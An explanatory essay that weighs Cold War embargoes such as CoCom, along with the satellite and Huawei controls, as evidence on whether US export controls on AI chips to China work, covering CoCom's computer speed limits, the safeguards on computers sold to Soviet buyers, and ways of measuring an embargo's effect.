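# Cold War technology embargoes as evidence on whether AI chip export controls work

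## The embargoes and the AI chip controls they are compared with

Technology denial means keeping a rival from obtaining a technology by refusing to sell it and stopping others from selling it. Since October 2022, the United States has used it against China's AI industry by restricting sales of AI chips and the machines that make them. An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, including the H200, and the Chinese company Huawei designs a rival line, the Ascend series.

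Nobody can yet know how the AI chip controls will turn out, so people argue about them largely from precedent. The United States and its allies withheld computers from the Soviet Union for decades, and the United States later withheld satellites, and then phone chips, from Chinese buyers. Supporters and critics of the controls draw opposite conclusions from these precedents, sometimes from the same one.

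### The earlier embargoes

The longest of these embargoes began in 1949, when Congress passed the Export Control Act and Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. CoCom was an informal body, with no treaty behind it, in which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept common lists of goods they would not sell to communist states. Its main target was the Soviet bloc, and a related body called ChinCom dealt with China. The lists covered "dual-use" technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. These included computers (from 1958), software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 comparison of CoCom with today's controls by the Dartmouth College political scientists Lind and Mastanduno. The members dissolved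 CoCom in 1994.

The Soviet Union responded by copying and stealing Western machines. Lind and Mastanduno report that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, created Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western equipment and technology, and that by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were assigned to steal it. This is the classic case of leakage, in which controlled goods or know-how reach the target anyway.

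The satellite controls targeted China. James Lewis, a former American negotiator on export controls who now criticises most of them, writes in *H200* that the United States let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites until 1997, and that Chinese engineers used the business to improve their rockets. Washington then blocked exports to China of American satellites and their components, including American components inside European satellites. From 1999 it did so through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting items that it classes as weapons. European manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free".

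The controls on Huawei were narrower because they targeted one company. In May 2019 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology, including chips, to try to keep its equipment out of the world's 5G mobile networks. In 2020 the administration extended the ban to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. The extension hurt Huawei's phones, which needed the newest chips. But in August 2023 the company surprised analysts with a phone that used an advanced chip made in China.

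### Making an advanced chip

To make a chip, engineers at a company such as Nvidia first design how billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, should fit together. Nobody can lay out that many by hand, so the engineers rely on electronic design automation software. Two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, are among the most popular suppliers of this software.

Nvidia then sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. The leading foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). China's leading foundry is the partly state-owned Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, is named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits. TSMC's most advanced node in 2025 was 3 nanometres.

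The foundry builds the circuit on a silicon disc layer by layer, using light to project a pattern onto the disc for each layer, a process called lithography. Finer patterns are easier to print with shorter wavelengths. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and each costs over $100 million, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), an assessment by the historian Chris Miller. A foundry without EUV can still make fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV machine, but the extra steps cost money and ruin more chips. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei on DUV machines, but it gets a much smaller share of usable chips than TSMC does.

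An AI processor also needs memory that can feed it data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory does this with stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. The best suppliers of this memory are also outside China. AI Frontiers reported that in mid-2025 Huawei and its partners were buying or smuggling from abroad most of the high-bandwidth memory for Huawei's AI processors.

Cost is a large part of the reason so few firms can do each of these things. Flamm (2024), in a review of *Chip War*, Miller's 2022 history of the industry, reports that a leading-edge production line cost around $1 million in 1965, when there were already 17 American producers of integrated circuits. By 2001 a leading-edge plant cost $2 billion and roughly three dozen producers worldwide were still competing. Today a production line costs around $15 billion and three firms remain. (Squatrito, in another review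 of *Chip War*, puts a state-of-the-art plant at over $20 billion.) Experience also matters, because the cost of each chip falls as a firm's cumulative output grows. A latecomer therefore starts with higher costs than its established competitors, even if it can afford the plant.

The supply chain therefore has several choke points, each controlled by one or a few companies. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it.

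### Two legal tools

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may supply goods only with a licence from the Commerce Department. In October 2023 the department added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In November 2026 it also added a company outside China, Singapore's Megaspeed, which was under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

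The Entity List alone would do little to stop a Chinese designer from ordering its chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The 13 entities of October 2023 also came under this rule, so a foundry in Taiwan that makes a chip for one of them needs a licence from Washington before it can deliver the chip, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American and the chip may contain no American parts. The rule reaches such chips because virtually no chip anywhere can be produced without some American tool or design program, according to the analyst Emily Kilcrease, whom Lind and Mastanduno quote.

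Under a separate test, American rules normally apply to a foreign product once its share of American content passes a threshold. In October 2023 the Biden administration set that threshold at zero for advanced lithography equipment bound for China.

### The AI chip controls since 2022

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines from SMIC. In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced broad controls on both chipmaking tools and AI chips, and Japan and the Netherlands soon imposed similar limits on tools. The limit on chips depended partly on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a cut-off at 600 gigabytes per second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, to stay just within the limits, and how a revision in October 2023 restricted both. The revision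 also required licences for 43 more countries, to stop Chinese subsidiaries from buying there. In December 2024 the administration added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of manufacturing equipment, and greatly widened the foreign direct product rule. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it published a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. The second Trump administration never enforced the scheme and announced in May that it would rescind it. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, but by August it had allowed them again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, and the following month the Commerce Department began to consider licences for it case by case, under the policy in the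 Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In November 2026 the department tightened the rules again with the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Two arguments from history

The case for denial, call it argument A, runs like this:

1. CoCom denied the Soviet Union advanced Western computers.
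2. The Soviet Union fell behind in computing and never caught up.
3. The denial was a main reason why it fell behind.
4. So denial works, and it can work against China.

The case against, argument B:

1. Controls leak, so the target gets much of the technology anyway.
2. Controls push other customers towards foreign rivals.
3. Controls spur the target, and third countries, to build substitutes.
4. So denial fails, and it costs the seller its market.

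People who use argument A in conversation tend to skip premise 3, the one it depends on most. A gap that opened during an embargo might have opened without the embargo. Argument B's first and third premises are in tension, because the more easily a country can smuggle in the original, the less reason it has to build a substitute. Argument A is about how far behind the target stays, while B is largely about what happens to the seller, so an embargo could hold back its target and still ruin some of the companies that obeyed it.

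Few people defend Argument A without qualification. Galeev and Sastry perhaps come closest in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, where they write of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". But much of their essay describes how badly its members enforced it and how Soviet agencies wasted what they acquired by bidding against each other for the same computers. They conclude that expectations for today's controls should be modest. The historian Mario Daniels, interviewed for TRT World's *Chip wars*, says one could argue that the Soviets never caught up, since they still lacked high-performance computers in 1989, but adds that China is a far more innovative country. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from AFSA, the association of American diplomats, notes that Moscow lobbied hard against the controls, which would be odd if they did no harm. That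 is some evidence of harm, though a government may also lobby against a mere nuisance. Others treat CoCom as a model to improve on. The Jamestown Foundation (2023), a Washington research institute, published a call for a new CoCom with effective enforcement.

Much of today's support for denial does not depend on the Soviet case. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, starts from China's plan to use AI in its military. It also answers B's third premise by arguing that Xi Jinping's drive for self-reliance is older than the chip controls and so cannot be a response to them. That leaves open whether the controls sped the drive up. As Rhodium Group describe the debate in December 2026, the AI company Anthropic and many China hawks support denial because they expect AI systems to take over the work of building their successors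 before long, and they want to use America's lead in computing power while it lasts.

Miller also supports denial without relying on argument A. In *Chip War* he judges the effect of Western controls on the Soviet lag to be overstated, but writes that restrictions on China "could also be a devastatingly powerful weapon". Flamm finds this odd and wonders what changed between the two cases. Flamm's own figures may partly explain the difference, since three leading-edge producers are much easier to police than dozens. By July 2025 Miller thought the controls on tools had significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking, while the controls on chips had not prevented Chinese labs from producing highly competitive models, though they might make it harder to run those models at scale. After Trump's H200 decision, Miller (2025) still warned in *Trump's Nvidia Chip Decision Lands Hard* that letting China have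 advanced semiconductors endangers both national security and the American AI industry.

Lewis gives the fullest version of argument B. Besides satellites, he cites American machine-tool makers that went out of business after Washington tightened controls on them in the 1980s, American makers of encryption software that foreign companies were displacing until the government lifted its restrictions, and Turkey, which built its own drones after Washington refused to supply American ones. He grants a few successes, such as controls on the know-how behind military jet engines. His policy is also less sweeping than "denial fails". In *The End of Export Controls*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he says the Japanese and Dutch restrictions on chipmaking equipment "have set China back years", and he recommends selling China chips but not the technology to produce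 them. So Lewis and Miller agree that the controls on chipmaking equipment have worked, but disagree about whether to sell China the chips.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, made a commercial version of the same case, arguing that America is better off with China dependent on American-designed chips. On this view, tighter controls would only speed China towards self-reliance. Phenomenal World (2025) credits his personal lobbying with the reversal on the H20.

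Lind and Mastanduno do not fully agree with either camp. They reject A's third premise, arguing that the Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology but fell behind because its economy was bad at absorption, which means putting acquired technology into reliable volume production and improving on it. They allow that the controls "likely mattered" but doubt that anyone can separate their effect from the other causes. China is much better at absorption, so they expect denial to achieve less this time, and they think scarcity may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. They also advise against a new CoCom, because a formal body would force allies that trade heavily with China to choose sides.

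Mastanduno and Lind still do not want to scrap the controls. Interviewed for *Texas National Security Review*'s "Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China" (2025), Mastanduno said the controls are worth the effort if the list stays short and focused, and that at best they make a "modest contribution" to staying ahead. Lind thinks they have given the United States some time, but that the value of that time depends on whether Americans use it to invest in their own capacity to innovate.

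## What it means for an embargo to work

Argument A ends with "denial works" and argument B with "denial fails", but people who say that an embargo worked may be making any of five claims:

1. Exclusion: the target never got the item.
2. Delay: the target got it later than it otherwise would have.
3. Scarcity: the target got fewer, or paid more for each.
4. Capability: the target could do less overall than it could have done without the embargo.
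5. Net gain: the embargoing side gained more from the embargo than it lost.

An embargo can achieve exclusion without reducing capability. Suppose an alliance bans sales of its best supercomputer to an invented country, Ruritania, and enforces the ban so well that none of the machines arrive. A neutral country then sells Ruritania a different machine that is just as fast, and Ruritania's weapons designers run the same simulations they would have run without the ban. Export control officials use the term "foreign availability" when an adequate substitute exists from a supplier outside the embargo.

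Now suppose there is no neutral supplier, and smugglers bring in 20 of the banned machines in the first year. Exclusion has failed, but without the ban Ruritania would have bought 500, along with spare parts, manuals and visits from the maker's engineers. With only 20 machines that keep breaking down, it can do far less computing. Counting smuggled machines can therefore show that exclusion failed, but not that the ban left capability unaffected.

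There is some Soviet evidence on scarcity. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report by a panel of the US National Academies, concluded that the controls slowed Soviet acquisition of Western technology and made it more expensive. The panel relied partly on Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence, which put Moscow's 1980 budget for collecting Western blueprints, documents and hardware at well over $1 billion. The controls did not account for all of that spending, since about 30 percent of the items the Soviets acquired were not under export control.

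Scarcity may also be hard to see where people look for it. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, Broadberry and Harrison's (2025) survey of three centuries of cases, recounts the Allied bombing of Schweinfurt in 1943, which destroyed half of Germany's ball-bearing industry with no visible effect on war production. The economist Mançur Olson later explained that Germany had plenty of bearings in stock and many unimportant uses for them, so it could keep the remaining supply for weapons. A government under embargo can do the same with computers. The shortage then falls on hospitals and universities, and an analyst who studies only missile design may find no effect. But each use of stocks or substitutes has an economic cost, and Broadberry and Harrison argue that observers who see a country survive an embargo tend to overlook these costs as they accumulate.

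Net gain is the hardest of the five to establish, because there is a dollar estimate of the costs but no credible one of the benefits. *Balancing the National Interest* lists two benefits of controls: they made it harder for the Soviet Union to upgrade its weapons, and they forced it to spend its own money on research it could otherwise have skipped. The Defense Department tried in 1985 to estimate what the loss of technology cost the West, but the report's panel found its method and conclusions unconvincing. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 estimate from the academies that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. The panel worried especially about sales to friendly countries. More than 60 percent of American exports in 1985 went to CoCom members and less than 1 percent to the Soviet bloc, so a licensing system that put off a few West German customers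 could easily cost more than the lost Soviet orders.

### Strategic embargo and economic warfare

Anyone testing for capability also has to ask which capability the embargo was meant to reduce. *Economic Containment* (Mastanduno 1993) distinguishes a strategic embargo from economic warfare. A strategic embargo withholds only items of military use, to weaken the target's armed forces, while economic warfare withholds much more, to weaken the whole economy that supports those forces.

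(The vocabulary is a mess. Broadberry and Harrison reserve "economic warfare" for armed attacks on an economy, such as blockade and bombing, while Mastanduno's version involves no violence. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, uses the term for any policy that aims to weaken the economic base of an adversary's power. He objects to calling CoCom a "sanction", because its members were trying to weaken the Soviet Union and not to make its leaders behave differently. On that view, it is no mark against CoCom that Soviet policy stayed the same.)

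Strategic embargoes and economic warfare need different tests. A strategic embargo worked if it made Soviet radars, missiles and submarines worse than they would otherwise have been, so a healthy Soviet growth rate is no evidence that it failed. Economic warfare was meant to reduce what the Soviet economy produced, and a few excellent weapons prove little about whether it did.

In practice, governments have trouble keeping the policies separate. Førland describes an economic argument that a good is strategic if the target needs it for its strategy but makes it inefficiently. Importing it frees workers and factories to make other things, including weapons. By this reasoning even a tractor might be strategic, and in both world wars the lists of banned goods grew until they covered almost everything. Similarly, under CoCom, Western companies equipped a Soviet truck plant on the Kama River that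 officials considered non-strategic until its trucks were used in the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

CoCom's purpose also changed over time. According to Mastanduno, economic warfare both rose and ended within CoCom's first decade. By the 1960s the members had settled on a narrow strategic embargo, which Lind and Mastanduno think worked reasonably well. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials again wanted to target the Soviet "war economy", but their allies mostly did not. So whether CoCom worked may depend on the decade and on whose aims it is judged against.

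There is at least a numerical estimate for the broader aim. *The economic consequences of geopolitical fragmentation* (Campos, Heid and Timini, 2024) compares trade across the Iron Curtain with trade inside each bloc, allowing for distance, common language and the size of each economy, and then simulates a Europe with no Iron Curtain. It estimates that the barrier acted like a tariff of 48 percent in 1951 and about 25 percent in the 1970s and 1980s. The barrier roughly halved trade between East and West and reduced annual consumption per person in the median Eastern country by close to 1 percent.

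That loss is real but hardly crippling, and CoCom caused only part of it. The estimate covers every obstacle to trade, including those the communist governments imposed themselves. But it may miss what mattered most about computers, because it uses total trade values, so a million dollars' worth of computers counts the same as a million dollars' worth of grain. Its Western bloc also includes only thirteen European countries, leaving out the United States and Japan.

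### What a lag costs

Much of the evidence is expressed in years because delay is easier to measure than capability. The lag is the time between the leading country's first delivery of a product and the rival's first delivery of a functional equivalent.

A few years may not sound like much, but computers improve exponentially. Suppose the performance of the leader's best machine starts at P and doubles every d years. After t years it is P × 2^(t/d). A rival with a lag of L years has what the leader had L years earlier, which is P × 2^((t−L)/d). Dividing the first by the second gives the leader's advantage:

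advantage = 2^(L/d)

If performance doubles every two years, a seven-year lag gives the leader an advantage of about 11 times (2^3.5). If it doubles every year, the same lag gives an advantage of 128 times (2^7).

| Lag | Advantage if performance doubles every two years | Advantage if performance doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 5.7 times | 32 times |
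| 7 years | 11 times | 128 times |
| 10 years | 32 times | 1,024 times |

The embargo accounts only for the lag it added. If Ruritania would have been five years behind anyway and the embargo made it seven, the embargo added two years. At a two-year doubling time, those two years would have doubled the leader's advantage, from a factor of about 5.7 to about 11.3.

The formula can also mislead because it ignores volume and quality. It compares the best machine on each side, so a country that delivers one hand-built prototype in a given year has the same lag as a country that delivers ten thousand machines. A copy may match the original's speed on paper but break down every week.

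A country with weaker technology can sometimes compensate by using more machines, if the work divides neatly among them. Lind and Mastanduno quote an AI expert's estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips to train a language model that an American company could train with 1,000 H100s. The extra chips are expensive, but a rich country can pay for them.

Many uses don't need the newest machine. The National Academies panel put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology. In computing, with a two-year doubling time, that lag would be a 6- to 32-fold disadvantage. Yet some deployed Soviet weapons were as modern as their Western counterparts. The Soviets gave weapons priority, and Western weapons often contained older technology than civilian customers could buy.

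### The embargo that did not happen

Delay, scarcity and capability all have to be judged against what would have happened without the embargo, which nobody can observe. Simply comparing the target with the leader is a mistake. This is easiest to see with two targets.

Suppose Ruritania has a neighbour, Freedonia, and the same alliance embargoes both countries with the same list. Smugglers bring each country the same 20 machines, and engineers in both take them apart and work out how to copy them. Freedonia's factories can mass-produce the copies, but Ruritania's make only a few hundred a year, many of which don't work. Ten years later, Freedonia is two years behind the alliance and Ruritania is eight. A historian might call the embargo a triumph if they knew only about Ruritania, or a waste of time if they knew only about Freedonia. But the embargo was the same in both cases, so the six-year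 difference must come from the factories.

The difference in factories is realistic. In *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of the same 1987 National Academies report, the panel argued that copying a high-density chip depends more on the manufacturing process than on anything an engineer can see in the chip. American companies setting up plants abroad needed a lot of time and care to duplicate their own products, even though they knew every detail of the process. The panel therefore thought that losing a few units of most products mattered little militarily. It made an exception for "keystone equipment", such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because a few of those machines can produce many other parts.

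The embargo could still have set Ruritania back, even though its own factories were the problem, because a country can use a computer that it could never build. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, come close to denying this when they argue that restricting Western technology won't change the rate of innovation in a system that cannot exploit it. That seems right about innovation, but without the embargo Ruritania might have bought the alliance's machines and been one year behind in the computers its scientists used. Freedonia, with good factories of its own, might also have been one year behind. In that case the embargo set Ruritania back seven years and Freedonia only one.

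Poor factories can cause a technological lag even without an embargo, and they can also make an embargo more damaging. Evidence that the Soviet Union was bad at absorbing foreign technology therefore does not, by itself, show that CoCom was unimportant.

### Verdicts on CoCom

Marks (2023) gives the most favourable verdict in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, writing that it is not too much of an exaggeration to give export controls, along with NATO, the key role in the Western victory. His evidence is the impression that Russia after 1989 looked like America in the early 1950s. That shows that Russia was behind, but not why, and Marks himself notes that Stalin had chosen to isolate the Soviet economy.

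Scholars who look at the whole economy are much less impressed. In *Western Economic Warfare, 1947–1967* (1968), the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson was sceptical that the embargo had achieved much. Milward (2002), in *The Economic Cold War*, credits him with the first attempt at a comprehensive study but considers the title exaggerated, because the book covers only the ban on exporting strategic goods. It also stops in 1967, too early to judge the controls on microelectronics in the 1970s and 1980s. The economic historians Vincent Geloso and Albrecht Ritschl cover the later period in a chapter of *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688* (2025). According to the editors' summary, they find that CoCom's economic effects were observable but relatively small, and that central planning did the Soviet bloc much more damage. They also find that Soviet industrial espionage brought observable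 but small gains.

Assessments of CoCom's effect on military technology are more favourable. Lind and Mastanduno report that Philip Hanson, in his 1981 study of Soviet acquisition of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress. Hanson could be right even if Geloso and Ritschl are right about the economy, because denying the Soviets a few machines could matter a great deal to a weapons programme while barely affecting national output.

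The other verdict comes from Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control effort. He estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. "Contributed to" leaves open how much of the lead was due to the controls. Mountain was not a neutral judge and had reason to claim a large effect, but two to five years is a modest claim.

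Later official estimates suggest opposite answers about how much the leaks helped the Soviet Union. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. If so, access to Western technology made a large difference, and a tighter embargo might have preserved more of the lead. The National Academies panel, looking at dual-use technology as a whole, saw no sign that the gap was closing and thought that dependence on outdated Western equipment might even be widening it. Both estimates could be roughly correct, because the Defense Department's covers only microelectronics.

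Levin and colleagues report that even studies designed to measure how export controls affected Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a significant effect. But so many other factors affected Soviet technology that these studies could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hanson's "probably" seems about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

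## How CoCom controlled computers

Any delay CoCom caused in Soviet computing came through decisions about particular machines, which it could not enforce itself. Its members had signed no treaty, and it had no inspectors and could not impose fines. Delegates agreed in Paris on what members should not sell to communist countries, and each government applied the agreement under its own laws.

### From proposal to licence

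Every few years the members reviewed the list of controlled goods. For the 1979 review, governments had to propose additions and deletions at least four months in advance. Other members could answer with counterproposals, and the delegates settled the text in two rounds. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), American officials prepared by comparing what Western, neutral and communist factories could already make, and by asking whether Soviet engineers could learn to build an item by taking it apart.

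CoCom's members kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They seldom argued about weapons or reactors. Most of CoCom's work concerned the industrial list, which included computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. A member could sell the less sensitive industrial goods in limited quantities, or if it monitored how the buyer used them. It needed an exception from CoCom to sell the most sensitive ones. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 149 by 1976.

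All CoCom decisions had to be unanimous, so a single member could block an exception or keep an obsolete item on the control list.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which sent the request to Paris. Delegates there met weekly to consider exceptions and were supposed to decide within 18 days, a deadline the Americans often missed. The company's government issued the licence if nobody objected, and could still allow the sale over an objection by declaring a national interest. Governments did this only about 12 times in 30 years, according to a State Department official whom OTA cites. More often they kept awkward cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

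American aid helped hold CoCom together in its early years. The Battle Act of 1951 let the United States cut off aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the East, and until 1955 American aid to Western Europe was worth more than all of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. The United States never carried out the threat, which weakened as aid shrank and trade grew. After that, members complied largely because they wanted to.

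### How fast was too fast

CoCom began controlling computers in 1958, according to *Computers for China* (Gong 2025), a history of Western computer sales to Beijing. Its members added computers to the embargo list in the same year that they cut it from 181 items to 118.

CoCom's members disagreed from early on about which computers to restrict. Britain rejected one American proposal because it would have embargoed business machines. In November 1968 the British delegate proposed relaxing controls on computers not meant for weapons or space work, citing their use in census-taking and mineral exploration. The American delegate replied that communist countries could use sophisticated computers to develop nuclear weapons and deliver missiles. Both were right, since the same computer could do civilian or military work. Under pressure from Western Europe, Washington did begin to permit some computer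 trade with Eastern Europe in the 1960s (Cappiello 2010, *Minding the Gap*).

Officials set limits on a computer's speed because delegates in Paris could look that up, whereas they could not see what a buyer would do with the machine. The limits applied to the "processing data rate", a rough measure of how much data a machine could process, in millions of bits per second. The table gives the rates of some machines that the Soviet Union owned or tried to buy in the 1970s.

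| Machine | Millions of bits per second | Soviet user or buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BESM-6 | 13 | Soviet-made | The most powerful Soviet computer |
| IBM 370/145 | 24.5 | Intourist, the travel agency | Licensed in 1976 |
| ICL 1906A | 44 | Serpukhov physics institute | Approved in 1971 |
| IBM 370/158 | 44 | Kama River truck plant | Approved in 1974–75 |
| Two IBM 370/158s | 88 | Intourist | Refused in 1975 |
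| Control Data Cyber 76 | 723.5 | Hydromet, the weather service | Refused in 1977 |

The historian Mario Daniels describes how the United States relaxed its limits on computer exports in *Safeguarding Détente* (2022; reprinted in 2024 by DAAD, the German academic exchange service). Until March 1974, American officials gave special scrutiny to any computer rated above 8 million bits per second and would probably refuse to let it be exported. That threshold covered even machines slower than the Soviet Union's own BESM-6. The White House officials Kissinger and Flanigan then signed a secret order, National Security Decision Memorandum 247, that raised the American threshold to 32 million bits per second. They also told officials to prepare a position for that year's CoCom review of computers.

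The new threshold let through medium-sized machines like the IBM 370/145. Their approval was supposed to be automatic, but the Defense Department still reviewed them, and a medium-sized computer with a large disc memory could still be restricted. CoCom was slightly stricter with China than with the Soviet Union. By March 1975, Gong reports, computers were the last of 42 items for which CoCom still had stricter licensing procedures for China.

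Ten years later CoCom's members agreed on new limits, which took effect on 1 January 1985. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985) reports that governments could license computers of 5 to 15 million bits per second on their own if they reported the sales to CoCom every month. The other members had 30 days to review sales of machines of 28 to 48 million, with a presumption in favour of civilian buyers. Sales above 48 million needed every member's consent. Pentagon officials called 48 million the "red line". Commerce Department officials insisted that the negotiators had explicitly rejected a red line, but admitted that the threshold existed in practice. The accord was looser on mainframes and personal computers and tighter on software and the larger minicomputers.

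If officials still calculated the rate in the same way, the 1985 rules gave favourable treatment to machines about as fast as the one CoCom had allowed into Serpukhov as a special exception in 1971. The limit rose by half in ten years, from 32 million to 48 million. If the speed of the best machines doubled every two years, they would have become 32 times faster over the same period. An embargo needs a limit that lags behind the best machines, but this one risked lagging behind ordinary office equipment too.

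### Exceptions during détente

In the early 1970s, as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ease their rivalry under détente, exceptions became routine. According to OTA's annual figures, CoCom refused 101 of 5,322 requests from 1974 to 1977. Computers accounted for half to two-thirds of the value it approved. About two-fifths of the requests came from the United States, the member with the strictest reputation, because American companies led the world in computers. The United States also raised the objection in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977.

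A refusal rate under 2 percent understates the embargo's effect, because exporters who expected a refusal could withdraw their requests, and others presumably never applied. In 1976 CoCom approved requests worth $162 million and refused $24 million, while exporters withdrew requests worth $187 million.

A British sale set the pattern. In the late 1960s International Computers Limited (ICL) began negotiating to sell two of its 1906A computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, which had the world's largest proton synchrotron, a particle accelerator. Prime Minister Edward Heath told Parliament that the sale was worth over £5 million (Hansard, 1971). The Soviets were even keener on the American Control Data 6600, which was about five times faster. Washington refused Control Data a licence in the summer of 1970 and vetoed the British sale in CoCom that November.

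Heath took the matter up with President Nixon in December. The State Department thought the sale could go ahead with safeguards, but the Defense Department opposed it outright. The worry was that physicists at Serpukhov would lend the computers to colleagues who needed them for nuclear test calculations. A panel of experts advised that a secret diversion would have to take at least about 25 percent of the machines' capacity to be worth the trouble, even if it lasted two years or more, and that foreign specialists at the institute would probably notice one that large. In May 1971 Nixon agreed to the sale on condition that Britain enforced the safeguards.

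ICL stationed engineers at the institute. In 1975 British and American officials revised the terms to match those for two newer American sales, to the Kama truck plant and the airline Aeroflot. Under those terms, the seller's engineers stayed with the computer for three years and had constant access to it. After that, inspections continued monthly with no end date, and the company sent Washington a monthly report on how the buyer used the machine's time. In other cases officials limited the stock of spare parts so that a computer would eventually break down if the seller withdrew, or they collected records of every computation for American intelligence to analyse. Daniels points out that the Soviet Union accepted such arrangements without protest, although it refused to admit international nuclear inspectors until 1986.

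The companies had to pay for these safeguards. ICL spent about £60,000 a year on them at Serpukhov according to an American diplomatic telegram, or £80,000 according to a source quoted in Frank Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* (2005). The British delegate to CoCom complained that ten years of quarterly inspections could cost more than the profit on a sale. American officials answered that safeguards were a matter of security, not cost.

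It is hard to know how well the safeguards worked. Control Data told Congress in 1977 that the Soviets had never violated an agreement. But any report of a violation came from the seller, which had little reason to find one if it hoped to sell Moscow another computer.

In 1975, Control Data applied to sell a Cyber 76 computer to Hydromet in Moscow, one of three world centres in a United Nations weather-forecasting network. American forecasters stood to gain from better Soviet data. Control Data offered to station two employees in Moscow, give them the only copy of the source code, and monitor the machine from a terminal in the United States. A group of 26 government experts found these safeguards inadequate, arguing that Soviet users could split a militarily useful calculation into 100-millisecond jobs that nobody could detect.

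Control Data replied that to steal just ten hours of computer time a month in 100-millisecond jobs, Soviet users would have to run 360,000 jobs, or 12,000 a day, which would show up in the logs. The company added that American nuclear work took the equivalent of 450 hours on a Cyber 76. The Commerce Department still refused the licence in June 1977.

Daniels attributes the change from the 25 percent rule to the 100-millisecond rule largely to the cooling of détente, and Control Data seems to have had the stronger argument about milliseconds. But the old rule would not have been safe for the Cyber 76, because a quarter of that machine's capacity was about 180 million bits per second, equal to four of the computers at the Kama plant.

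### The Bucy report

J. Fred Bucy, a physicist and executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, objected that safeguards could at best stop Soviet users from running the wrong programs, but could not stop them from learning. He led a Defense Department panel on export controls whose report, published in February 1976, shaped American policy for years.

Bucy's panel argued that a country's lead comes from knowing how to design and manufacture things. Finished products rarely reveal that knowledge, and the panel thought reverse engineering was a poor way to acquire it. Detailed manufacturing instructions reveal far more, especially when the seller's engineers also teach the buyer's. A seller can stop supplying spare parts for a computer, but it can't withdraw know-how it has already taught. The panel concluded that the United States should concentrate on controlling design and manufacturing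 know-how, together with the "keystone" equipment that lets a country produce many other things.

This was a good argument, and it fits the National Academies panel's later finding that a few smuggled units of most products mattered little. American controls grew, however, even though controlling know-how might have shortened the list by letting officials worry less about products. In August 1977 the earlier panel's recommendations became Defense Department policy, and in 1979 Congress wrote some of them into law. The department then drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. A list of critical know-how has no obvious limit because, as Lind and Mastanduno explain, the same know-how lies behind both civilian and military products, whereas officials could often tell a civilian buyer of a product from a military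 one.

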